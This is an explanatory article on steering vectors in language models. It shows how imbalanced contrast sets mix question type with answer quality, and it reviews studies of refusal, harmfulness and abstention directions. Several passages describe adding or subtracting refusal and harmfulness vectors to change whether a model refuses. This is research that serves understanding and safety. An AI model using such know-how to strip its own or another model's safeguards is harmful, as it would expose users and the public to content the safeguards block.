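# Confounded contrast sets in steering vectors: separating the type of question from the quality of the answer

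## Steering vectors and the contrast sets they are built from

A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a direction in a language model's internal state. Researchers add it to that state while the model runs to change what the model writes. They have built steering vectors to make models refuse more requests, flatter users less or answer more truthfully. The standard method starts from a contrast set, which contains positive examples that show the property the vector should capture (the target property) and negative examples that lack it. The researcher runs the model on both groups, averages the internal states within each group, and subtracts the negative average from the positive one to get the vector.

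The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the groups. If the positive examples answer a different kind of question than the negative ones, the vector contains that difference too, and adding it to the model may do little or may push behaviour the wrong way. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. Anyone can download these models' parameters, which gives researchers access to their internal states. The figures may not carry over to much larger commercial systems.

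### Activations, layers and heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in several of the main steering studies, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers (Braun 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

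In each layer, a set of independent attention heads first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in, so the vector at each token is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Unless a study specifies otherwise, an activation is the content of the residual stream after a particular layer at a particular token.

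Steering assumes that some properties of a text, such as its sentiment or whether it is a refusal, correspond roughly to directions in this space of 4,096 dimensions. Braun finds plenty of evidence that some do, at least approximately, which is all steering requires. He considers the stronger claim, that nearly all properties do, almost certainly false.

### From a contrast set to a vector

Write $a(x)$ for the activation that a text $x$ produces at a chosen layer and token. With $N_+$ positive examples and $N_-$ negative ones, the difference of means is

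$$s = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} a(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} a(x_j^-).$$

To steer, the researcher replaces the activation $a$ at that layer with

$$a + \lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A negative $\lambda$ subtracts the vector and should produce the opposite behaviour. Later layers then compute on the altered activation as if the model had arrived there by itself. Large values of $\lambda$ spoil the text, so in practice people try several and settle on a compromise.

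The best-known version of the method is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. One of their corrigibility questions is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A gives consent and option B withholds it.

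The researchers make two texts from this question, both containing the same question and options. The positive text ends with the letter A, as though the model had just chosen to consent, and the negative text ends with the letter B. They record the model's activation at the final letter of each text and subtract the negative from the positive. They do this for 290 corrigibility questions (the other behaviours had between 360 and 1,000) and average the differences to get the steering vector. Building the vector takes less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. When the model later answers a new prompt, they multiply the vector by the strength and add it at every token after the end of the user's prompt.

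Panickssery and colleagues checked whether a single answer letter could represent a behaviour by letting the model continue after the letter, and found that it usually went on to justify the answer it had supposedly given. They also plotted the activations. In the early layers the points separated only by letter, A or B, but about a third of the way through the layers they began to separate by behaviour as well. To choose a layer, the team tried every one and measured the effect on held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model.

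The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. Chat models wrap each user message in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model refused (in Llama 2, only in the later layers). The team also asked a model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Adding the vector from the end of the request tended to turn the answer to yes, but when they added the one from the end of the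 template, the answer stayed no. A researcher who reads activations at the wrong token can therefore mistake a refusal vector for a harmfulness vector.

Activations can also come from outside the residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) look for the attention heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones, and shift only those heads' outputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of the Alpaca model from 32.5% to 65.1%.

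### How researchers score a vector

Researchers usually test whether a vector works in one of two ways. The one that takes less work uses multiple-choice questions that were not used to build the vector. The researcher measures the probability that the model gives to the answer letter matching the target behaviour, with and without the vector. For corrigibility in Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues report an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Braun uses a similar measure, the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to the two answer tokens before it converts them to probabilities. This difference can still change noticeably when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

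The other way is to let the model write freely and ask a second model, the judge, to rate the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers on a ten-point scale for how much of the behaviour they displayed, but warn that its scores can shift with the wording of the rating prompt. Li and colleagues found that their judge model slightly overestimated truthfulness compared with human raters.

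The two scores can disagree, so a claim that a vector "works" may hold for only one of them. In Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the refusal vector at strength 1 raised the probability of the refusing answer on multiple-choice questions from 0.74 to 0.89, but GPT-4's average rating of the free-text answers was 4.62 with and without the vector. With the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the multiple-choice probability fell from 0.69 to 0.62, while the free-text rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26. Averages also hide differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that a vector's effect varies widely from one input to the next, and on some inputs is the reverse of the intended one.

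### Why the mean, and not something cleverer

Steering vectors can also be built without subtracting averages. One could take the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, either of the activations or of the differences between the positive and negative members of each pair. One could also train a linear classifier to tell positive from negative activations and use its weights as the vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares these options and gives an argument for using the mean.

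The argument goes like this. Take pairs of a positive activation $h_+$ and a negative activation $h_-$, and look for the one vector $v$ that, added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners. That means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2.$$

The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best $v$ is the mean of the differences. Principal components instead give the directions of greatest variance. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same fixed vector, the mean of the differences is exactly that vector. But the differences then have no variance, so their first principal component does not exist. The first principal component of the activations themselves may follow something irrelevant, such as the topic of the question, if topic varies most.

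In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean performed best on all seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 85.7% with the mean, 79.5% with the classifier and 64.3% with the principal component of the differences. The classifier's lower scores may be partly due to the length of its vector. Im and Li note that this vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean's but was much shorter, and they tried strengths only up to 3. In free text, the classifier scored higher than the mean on three of the seven behaviours, and by a wide margin on corrigibility.

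On questions where the unsteered model already leaned towards the target answer, adding the mean vector lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, whereas the classifier's vector raised it. The reported falls are so large (44 points for corrigibility) that they seem hard to reconcile with the 85.7% average for the whole test, so their exact sizes deserve some caution. A fall is at least understandable, because the mean vector is built to move negative examples to where the positive ones are, and it pushes examples that are already there too far.

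The mean is still a sensible default because it takes little compute and has little to tune. But the proof covers only activations, not behaviour. It shows that the mean is the best single vector for moving the negative half of a data set to the positive half, whatever distinguishes the halves, so it gives no protection against bad data.

### Matched pairs, unpaired sets and confounds

In the slang example, the positive and negative texts are a matched pair because they share the same question. Panickssery and colleagues chose this format because, they argue, other variables cancel if only the answer varies. The question does cancel, since each question appears exactly once on each side of the subtraction. But the answers can still differ in other ways, including the letter, which cancels only if the positive answer is A about as often as it is B.

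In an unpaired set, the examples on one side have no matching examples on the other. Zhao and colleagues, for example, took their harmful requests from three collections written to test safety and their harmless ones from Alpaca's data, a general set of instructions. Unpaired sets are common and often reasonable, particularly when the target property belongs to the question itself, so the two sides can't share a question. But because the harmful and harmless requests come from different sources, they may also differ in length, phrasing or subject.

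Pairing two answers to the same question ensures that both halves of the contrast set contain the same questions, but it does not change the resulting vector. As Braun points out, the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages, so shuffling the partners at random would give the same vector. An unpaired set with the same mix of questions on both sides could therefore work just as well, and pairs whose members answer different questions would lose the benefit.

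A confound is a property other than the target that differs systematically between the two halves of a contrast set. If a gardener feeds only the tomatoes along a sunny wall and leaves those in the shade unfed, the fed plants may grow taller because of the feed, the sun, or both. More careful measurement can't separate the two effects, because every fed plant also had sun. In steering, the usual contrast set for correctness compares right answers that the model also judges right with wrong answers that it also judges wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) analyses the resulting direction as the sum of a correctness direction and a self-judgement direction.

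It is easy to confound question type with answer quality without noticing. Suppose someone builds a vector for good answers from a few thousand of a model's scored answers to assorted questions, using the top-scoring answers as positives and the bottom-scoring ones as negatives. If the model is reliable on factual questions with one settled answer (which river runs through Vienna?) but rambles on questions of opinion (is it better to rent or to buy?), the positives will be mostly factual and the negatives mostly opinion. Even if every score is accurate, the difference of means will then reflect question type as well as answer quality. Adding this vector when the model answers a question about renting may make the answer sound like a reply to a factual question without making it any better.

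## How a difference in question type ends up in the vector

The mix of questions in the two groups of a contrast set affects how much of the resulting steering vector comes from question type and how much from answer quality. A simple model of the activations gives the exact relation. The model is idealised and the worked example uses made-up numbers, but researchers have also introduced similar imbalances into real data and measured the damage.

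### A linear model of the activations

Take a collection of answers, some good and some poor, to questions that are either open-ended or factual. Suppose that the activation for each answer, at a fixed layer and token, is

$$a = c + T\,t + Q\,q + \varepsilon.$$

Here $T$ is $+1$ for an open-ended question and $-1$ for a factual one, and $Q$ is $+1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a poor one. The vector $c$ is common to all answers, $t$ is the direction for question type, $q$ is the direction for answer quality, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero in every group. Swapping a factual question for an open-ended one moves the activation by $2t$, and swapping a poor answer for a good one moves it by $2q$.

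Let $p$ be the share of open-ended questions among the good answers and $r$ their share among the poor ones. The average of $T$ is then $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$ for the good answers and $2r-1$ for the poor ones, so the two group averages are

$$\text{good: } c + (2p-1)\,t + q, \qquad \text{poor: } c + (2r-1)\,t - q,$$

and the difference of means is

$$s = 2q + 2(p-r)\,t.$$

The constant cancels, and the noise shrinks as the set grows. Question type cancels only if $p = r$, meaning that both sides have the same share of open-ended questions, whether that is 50% or 70%. Collecting more answers with the same imbalance doesn't help, because the second term doesn't depend on the number of examples.

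In the renting example, where the good answers were mostly factual, $p$ is small and $r$ is large. The second term is then negative, and the vector pushes towards factual questions instead of open-ended ones.

Matched pairs make $p$ equal to $r$, but if the good answer in each pair belongs to an open-ended question and the poor one to a factual question, the extra $2t$ stays in the average. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) addresses this problem of learning to steer from pairs in which several concepts change at once.

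Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the error in the estimated effect depends on how much that variable's average differs between the treated and untreated groups. Here the omitted variable is $T$, and its average differs by $2(p-r)$. The outcome in steering is a list of several thousand numbers, so the error has a direction as well as a size.

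### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones belong to open-ended questions, so $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$. Let $t$ and $q$ be at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1. The factor of three is arbitrary, but question type plausibly has the larger effect on activations, since it affects the whole wording of a question, while one wrong name can make an answer poor.

The formula gives $s = 2q + 1.6\,t$. The vector has a component of 2 along quality and $1.6 \times 3 = 4.8$ along question type, so its length is $\sqrt{2^2 + 4.8^2} = 5.2$. Its cosine is $2/5.2 = 0.38$ with $q$ and $4.8/5.2 = 0.92$ with $t$, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. The researcher built the vector to capture good answers, but it mostly captures open-ended questions.

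The question-type component dilutes the quality component, $2q$, even though all of it is still in the vector. Too large a push makes a model's text incoherent, and the question-type component takes up most of the push the model can tolerate. Some researchers also fix the length of the vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) rescale every vector to length one and then choose the size of the push separately. At length one, the vector in the example moves the activation only 0.38 units along $q$, 38% as far as a pure quality vector would. Recovering the full push along $q$ takes 2.6 times the steering strength, which also moves the activation 2.4 units along question type.

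**Inversion.** The question-type component can also do harm of its own. Imagine steering on a factual question, such as the year in which a treaty came into force. A push towards open-ended questions might make the model weigh up several perspectives when it should name the year, and its answer gets worse. Suppose that the quality of the answers rises by 1 for each unit of movement along $q$ and falls by 0.5 for each unit along $t$. The length-one vector then changes quality by

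$$1 \times 0.38 - 0.5 \times 0.92 \approx -0.08.$$

This vector is inverted. It points from the average poor answer to the average good one, but it makes answers slightly worse on average.

In general, let $b_q$ be the change in behaviour per unit along $q$, taken as positive, and $b_t$ the change per unit along $t$. Adding $s$ changes the behaviour by $2b_q\lVert q\rVert + 2(p-r)\,b_t\lVert t\rVert$, so the vector inverts when

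$$(p-r)\,b_t\,\lVert t\rVert < -\,b_q\,\lVert q\rVert.$$

For the vector to invert, the imbalance must push question type in the direction that harms the behaviour, and that harm must outweigh the benefit from $q$. With the numbers above, this happens once the gap $p - r$ exceeds two-thirds. If the harm per unit along $t$ were below a third, no imbalance could invert the vector, because the gap can't be larger than 1.

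| Open-ended among good / poor answers | Component along $t$ | Cosine with $q$ | Change in quality at length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% / 40% | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 70% / 30% | 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 80% / 20% | 3.6 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 90% / 10% | 4.8 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| 100% / 0% | 6.0 | 0.32 | −0.16 |

In this illustration, the effect on behaviour shrinks much faster than the cosine. A 60/40 split, which few people would notice by reading the examples, leaves the cosine at 0.86 but removes 40% of the effect.

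$b_t$ can also have the opposite sign. If moving along $t$ raised quality by 0.5 per unit, the vector from the 90/10 set would raise it by 0.85, close to the 1.00 of a pure quality vector. The vector would seem to work well, although more than half of the gain would come from question type.

### When no calculation can separate the two

Now let every good answer belong to an open-ended question and every poor one to a factual question, so that $p = 1$ and $r = 0$. The difference of means is $2q + 2t$. Only two of the four possible combinations, or cells, contain any data:

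- good answers to open-ended questions, with average $c + t + q$
- poor answers to factual questions, with average $c - t - q$

Both averages depend only on the sum $t + q$, so adding any vector $d$ to $q$ and subtracting it from $t$ leaves them unchanged. In particular, the data would look the same if quality had no effect on the activations and question type accounted for the whole difference. A classifier or a principal component could not separate the two effects either, since each is computed from the same activations. Separating them requires information from outside the set, such as some poor answers to open-ended questions.

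*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies the same problem in a sycophancy benchmark. The benchmark compares different timings of a user's rebuttal, but the rebuttals also differ in whether they name a target answer. The paper concludes that when two features change together like this, "no reanalysis can pull them apart", and its remedy is to build the condition missing from the original design.

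The confound can also be nearly complete in steering. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in a task with two possible labels, "contradiction" and "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second). On items where the right label is "contradiction", the models succeed almost exactly when they output that label and fail when they output "entailment". The difference between successes and failures should therefore be roughly the difference between the two labels. Adding it could make the model switch labels without reasoning any better about the sentences. According to the paper, the same should happen in any two-way classification task where a model's failures fall mainly in one class.

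A 90/10 imbalance is much less serious. With 1,000 good and 1,000 poor answers, there are still 100 poor answers to open-ended questions and 100 good answers to factual ones. Within the open-ended questions, subtracting the mean of the poor answers from the mean of the good ones gives $2q$, with no $t$ in it. The plain difference of means doesn't use this comparison.

### When quality has a different direction for each question type

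So far a good answer has differed from a poor one by the same $2q$ whatever the question. That may be wrong. An interaction term allows for the difference:

$$a = c + T\,t + Q\,q + TQ\,m + \varepsilon.$$

The product $TQ$ is $+1$ for good open-ended and poor factual answers, and $-1$ for the other two cells. The step from poor to good is now $2(q+m)$ for open-ended questions and $2(q-m)$ for factual ones, and the difference of means becomes

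$$s = 2q + 2(p-r)\,t + 2(p+r-1)\,m.$$

In the worked example, $m$ cancels because $p + r = 1$. In a set with 90% open-ended questions on both sides, question type cancels because $p = r$, but $1.6\,m$ stays in the vector, so the vector mostly reflects what makes an open-ended answer good. Only an even split on both sides removes both $t$ and $m$. If $m$ is longer than $q$, a vector built from open-ended questions alone points away from good answers on factual questions. In the completely confounded set, $m$ adds the same amount to both cells, so the subtraction removes it.

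Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) measured a similar interaction for truth in *Truth is Universal*, with grammatical form in place of question type. They gave Llama 3 8B true and false statements on six topics, each in an affirmative version ("the city of Bhopal is in India") and a negated one. They fitted an equation with a separate constant for each data set, a general truth direction, and a second direction that plays the role of $m$ and is multiplied by both truth and grammatical form. The general direction separated true from false statements of both forms almost perfectly. The second direction did so for affirmative statements, but it ranked false above true almost every time for negated ones. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learned a mixture of the two directions and failed on negated ones.

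The size of the interaction depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the comparison at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements misclassified nearly all negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well by the middle layers.

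Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable in early layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic. So $t$, $q$ and $m$ are specific to one layer of one model, and a contrast set that gives a clean vector at one layer may give a distorted one a few layers earlier. Neither study steered a model with its directions, so both are evidence about activations, not behaviour.

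### Planting a topic skew in real data

Xenos and colleagues tested the effect on steering directly. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that measures whether steering can bring a concept, such as fishing or islands, into a model's answers to unrelated instructions. They grouped the instructions into five topics according to their activations and built two data sets of equal size, one that kept the natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

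A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one of them makes the score low.

The team most closely followed a variant of the difference-of-means vector, which subtracts the mean of all concepts' average activations from the target concept's average activation. It scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics and 0.306 with the skewed mix, a 46% drop. With the skewed mix, its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849.

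The team then corrected the skewed vector in two ways. The first, which they call the oracle, used the known topic labels to find the topic direction and removed that component from the vector. This raised the score to 0.583. The second, their own projection method, used the concept labels but no topic labels. It lowered the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, which is 88% of the same method's score on the natural mix.

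The oracle result is the most informative of these. Removing a single direction returned the score to about where it had been before the skew, so the loss is hard to attribute to anything else about the skewed data, such as less variety in the examples.

The score also fell by about as much as would be expected from dilution. If the topic direction is at right angles to the concept's, a vector with a cosine of 0.849 to the topic can have a cosine of at most 0.53 with the concept. The agreement is loose, though, because the score doesn't measure the push along the concept and doesn't start from zero. Unsteered models score about 0.16 on the full benchmark, and if the same holds for these ten concepts, the skew removed nearly two-thirds of the vector's effect. But 0.306 is still above 0.16, so the skew weakened the effect without reversing it.

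The 46% figure may not be typical. Grouping the instructions by their activations produces topics that are far apart in activation space, so the planted direction was probably strong. The skew was in topic, and the target was a concept rather than the quality of an answer. Any skew that the comparison examples shared would cancel, but Xenos and colleagues report only the 90% figure and not the topic mix of those examples. For this experiment, they also don't name the model or give a margin of error, so the gap between the oracle's 0.583 and the original 0.565 may be noise.

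### How much imbalance a vector survives

An experiment with a different deliberate mixture of pairs suggests that small imbalances often do little harm. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, replaced a growing share of the contrast pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another, such as power-seeking. They did this for six behaviours in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, building each vector from 800 pairs and testing it on 200 multiple-choice questions. Steering mostly kept working until 10 to 20% of the pairs came from the other behaviour, and could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

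The foreign pairs tilted the vector towards their own behaviour, as the formula predicts. The damage was clearest when the two behaviours had nearly opposite vectors. Steering then had less effect on the intended behaviour, and the injected behaviour became stronger. When the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller, and in several cases the mixture improved steering. In a few tests on the two larger models, the injected behaviour didn't increase.

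Anderson and colleagues also tried swapping the positive and negative labels on some pairs. This mostly made the vector shorter and barely changed its direction, so retuning the steering strength can recover nearly all of the loss. Retuning doesn't help with a confound, because it changes only the vector's length and a confound changes its direction.

In another test, the team deliberately rotated vectors away from the correct direction. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but vectors at moderate angles still worked, though results varied widely between trials. Some tolerance is expected because the cosine falls slowly at first. But some rotated vectors steered better than the original, which the dilution argument can't explain unless the added component happened to help.

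Using about 8,000 pairs instead of 800 made the results vary less from run to run, but the foreign pairs did just as much damage. Anderson and colleagues point out that moderate contamination can be hard to notice, because the vector still steers the intended behaviour while also introducing another.

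## Checking whether the two sets ask different kinds of question

The surest way to keep question type out of a steering vector is to use the same questions in both sets. Researchers can't do this when they build a vector from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, as they often do for refusal and abstention. Those activations depend only on the prompt, so using the same prompts in both sets would give a difference of zero. The two sets need different prompts, and the researcher has to find out how they differ apart from the intended contrast.

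### Harmful requests and refusals

Researchers usually compute a refusal vector by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the two sets differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse. In the linear model, with harmfulness replacing question type ($t$) and refusal replacing quality ($q$), this is the completely confounded set, whose difference of means is $2q + 2t$. The missing cells are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

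Zhao and colleagues filled these two cells for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of plainly harmful requests, so the team added Sorry-Bench to find enough harmful requests that the models answered. Sorry-Bench covers 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "strangle" options on the stock market.

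| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | AdvBench, JailbreakBench, Sorry-Bench |
| Harmless request | XSTest | Alpaca, rest of XSTest |

At each layer, the team averaged the activations in each of the two common cells (refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones) and checked which average the requests in the other two cells were closer to. By this measure, requests grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the user's request and mainly by refusal at the end of the chat template. The cells come from different sources, but source alone can't explain the result, because the refused harmless requests all came from XSTest and were closer to the harmless average at one token and the refused average at the other.

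The team then built a harmfulness vector from activations at the end of the request and a refusal vector from activations at the end of the template. Both vectors came mainly from the common cells, so the data were still confounded and only the token position differed. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two vectors was about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new requests had an average cosine with the refusal vector of 0.57 when the model refused them and −0.14 when it answered them.

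The two vectors pointed in different directions, but both could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness vector reached a refusal rate of 94% at its best layer, and the refusal vector reached 100%. The harmfulness vector was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. A researcher who only counted refusals in Llama 3 could not tell which of the two vectors they had built.

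The task with the question reversed was meant to show whether a vector makes the model see a request as harmful or pushes it towards refusing. The prompt describes a user's request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one should now say "Certainly", a word that normally begins an agreement, while a model pushed towards refusing should tend to say "No". In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness vector often made the model answer "Certainly" to harmless requests, but adding the refusal vector generally did not. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness vector changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal vector did not. The team found similar patterns with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3, which needed its own wording because small models sometimes ignored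 the added question and responded to the original request.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness vector changes how the model judges a request. The evidence about the refusal vector is weaker, because Zhao and colleagues count every "No" in this task as a refusal, even though "No" answers the question and a model that refused would decline to say whether the request was harmful. The unsteered model already says "No" to harmless requests, so a vector that leaves that answer unchanged may be producing something like refusal, making negative words more likely, or doing very little.

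The team also added the two vectors at different tokens. They added the harmfulness vector only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal vector had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole prompt, including the template. Adding a vector at the last tokens before the answer could favour "No" directly and hide a change in the model's judgement. It would be fairer to let the model write freely, count the replies that decline to answer, and add both vectors at the same tokens.

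### Refused against answered harmful requests

The harmfulness label can also be held constant. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, built a refusal vector for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by subtracting the average activation on harmful requests the model answers from the average on harmful requests it refuses. They argue that using harmful requests on both sides reduces the influence of harmful content on the vector. In the linear model, $t$ cancels and the difference is $2(q+m)$, where $m$ allows for the language model representing refusal of a harmful request differently from refusal of a harmless one.

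Even if every request in both sets is labelled harmful, one set may be more harmful than the other. The harmful requests that a model answers aren't a random sample of all harmful requests. They may be milder or more ambiguous, or they may concern subjects that safety training covered less well. The two sets may also come from different sources. Because AdvBench yields hardly any answered requests, someone might take the refused requests from AdvBench and the answered ones from Sorry-Bench, which would replace a difference in harmfulness with a difference between two benchmarks.

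*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these contrasts in Gemma 2 9B. The usual vector, refused harmful requests minus answered harmless ones, had a cosine of 0.47 with the vector for refused minus answered harmful requests. The vector for refused minus answered harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.10 with the usual vector and 0.28 with the one from harmful requests.

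If refusal had the same direction for every request, the vectors from all-harmful and all-harmless requests would be the same apart from noise. Noise explains part of the gap. Vectors built from two halves of the harmless data had a cosine of 0.77 with each other, compared with 0.86 for the harmful data and 0.92 for the usual contrast. The rest of the gap could arise because the model represents refusing a harmful request differently from refusing a harmless one (a large $m$), or because the requests in the four cells differ in other ways. The cosines can't distinguish these explanations. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual vector reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests and is not a general refusal direction.

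### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that aren't harmful. Joad and colleagues built separate vectors for 11 categories from four benchmarks. Seven concern safety or content, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that call for a refusal.

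The cosines between these vectors varied widely. Hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while incomplete requests and harmless requests that look dangerous had a cosine of −0.06. Repeated samples from one category usually gave a cosine above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't account for the differences. The vectors fell into two clusters, one for safety and content and the other for the remaining four categories. Zhao and colleagues, who compared only categories of harm, found that refusal vectors were more alike. In Qwen2, the refusal vector for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with those for other kinds of harm, while the average for the harmfulness vector was 0.6. The reason for a refusal therefore seems to affect the refusal vector more than the kind of harm does, and the kind of harm seems to affect the harmfulness vector more than the refusal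 vector.

The source of the prompts may also have affected the vectors. Four of the safety categories came from Sorry-Bench and one each from XSTest, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, which also supplied the four categories unrelated to safety. The researchers point out that CoCoNot's safety vector still falls in the safety cluster, so the clusters don't simply follow the source. But in their table of cosines, that vector is closer than any of the other six safety vectors to each of CoCoNot's four non-safety vectors. A shared source would produce this pattern, although CoCoNot's safety category may simply be broader than the others.

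The team tested the vectors on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, half of which Gemma refused without steering. At a high strength of 100, every vector raised refusals to at least 92% on both kinds of prompt. The vectors differed more at lower strengths. At a strength of 60, the vector from incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of the benign prompts, and the one from requests for help with crimes made it refuse all of them. These percentages are uncertain, because at the weakest strength Gemma refused far fewer benign prompts than the 50% it should have started from. In Qwen 7B, the vector from incomplete requests left the refusal rate at 50% even at high strength.

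The wording of the refusals varied more. A judge model classified steered replies to 25 harmful prompts for each vector. In Gemma, the vector from requests that treat the model as a person produced only refusals that cited the model's limitations, and the vector from requests for help with crimes produced safety refusals 88% of the time. With the vector from incomplete requests, Gemma said 76% of the time that it didn't understand. The effect was weaker in the other models. In Llama 3 and Qwen, even the vector from requests that treat the model as a person produced safety refusals more than any other kind.

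The team looked for a common component with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered benign ones. In the layer they steered, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. Joad and colleagues take this overlap as a sign of a common core of refusal features. The overlap could also arise because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts, so anything that sets that pool apart from the other prompts would appear in all ten.

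They also tested whether topic caused the differences between categories. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a vector to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the vector. Rewriting safety prompts as requests for abilities the model lacks raised the number of refusals citing limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites in the opposite direction raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which may be little more than chance, and two others had no measurable effect. The first result shows that the kind of request can change a vector while the topic stays fixed, but it doesn't rule out an effect of topic.

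### Unanswerable questions and "I don't know"

Abstention has the same problem as refusal. A vector from unanswerable minus answerable questions could represent whether the question has an answer or whether the model is about to say it doesn't know. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) built such vectors for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. Each example was a passage and a question about it, which counted as unanswerable if the passage lacked the necessary information. They prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" in that case.

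The team computed a difference of means at every layer and at each template token after the request. They then added each candidate vector to the activations for a separate set of questions and kept the one that most raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". So they defined the sets by whether the question was answerable and chose the vector by its effect on abstention. This choice may favour a layer and token where the model prepares its reply, but it doesn't change the examples, so it can't remove other differences between the two kinds of question.

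The sets could differ in other ways, depending on where the examples came from. In two of the four data sets, the unanswerable examples are original questions with the right passage replaced by a similar one that doesn't contain the answer. A vector from those data could capture a poor match between passage and question. In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions were written to look plausible for the passage. The vectors transferred fairly well between data sets. When the vector came from the same data set, scores based on projection onto it identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama 3 and 81.9% in Gemma. On other data sets the rate dropped by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. A vector that captured a flaw in how one data set was constructed would be unlikely to transfer this well.

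This transfer doesn't show whether the vector represents the question's status or the tendency to abstain. But the projection identified more of the unanswerable questions than the model declined to answer, even when the prompt invited it to abstain. The activations must therefore contain information about the question's status that the model doesn't always use when it replies. Adding the vector with enough strength still made the model abstain in 96% of cases. Similarly, the harmfulness vector in Llama 3 represented a property of the request but could also trigger a behaviour.

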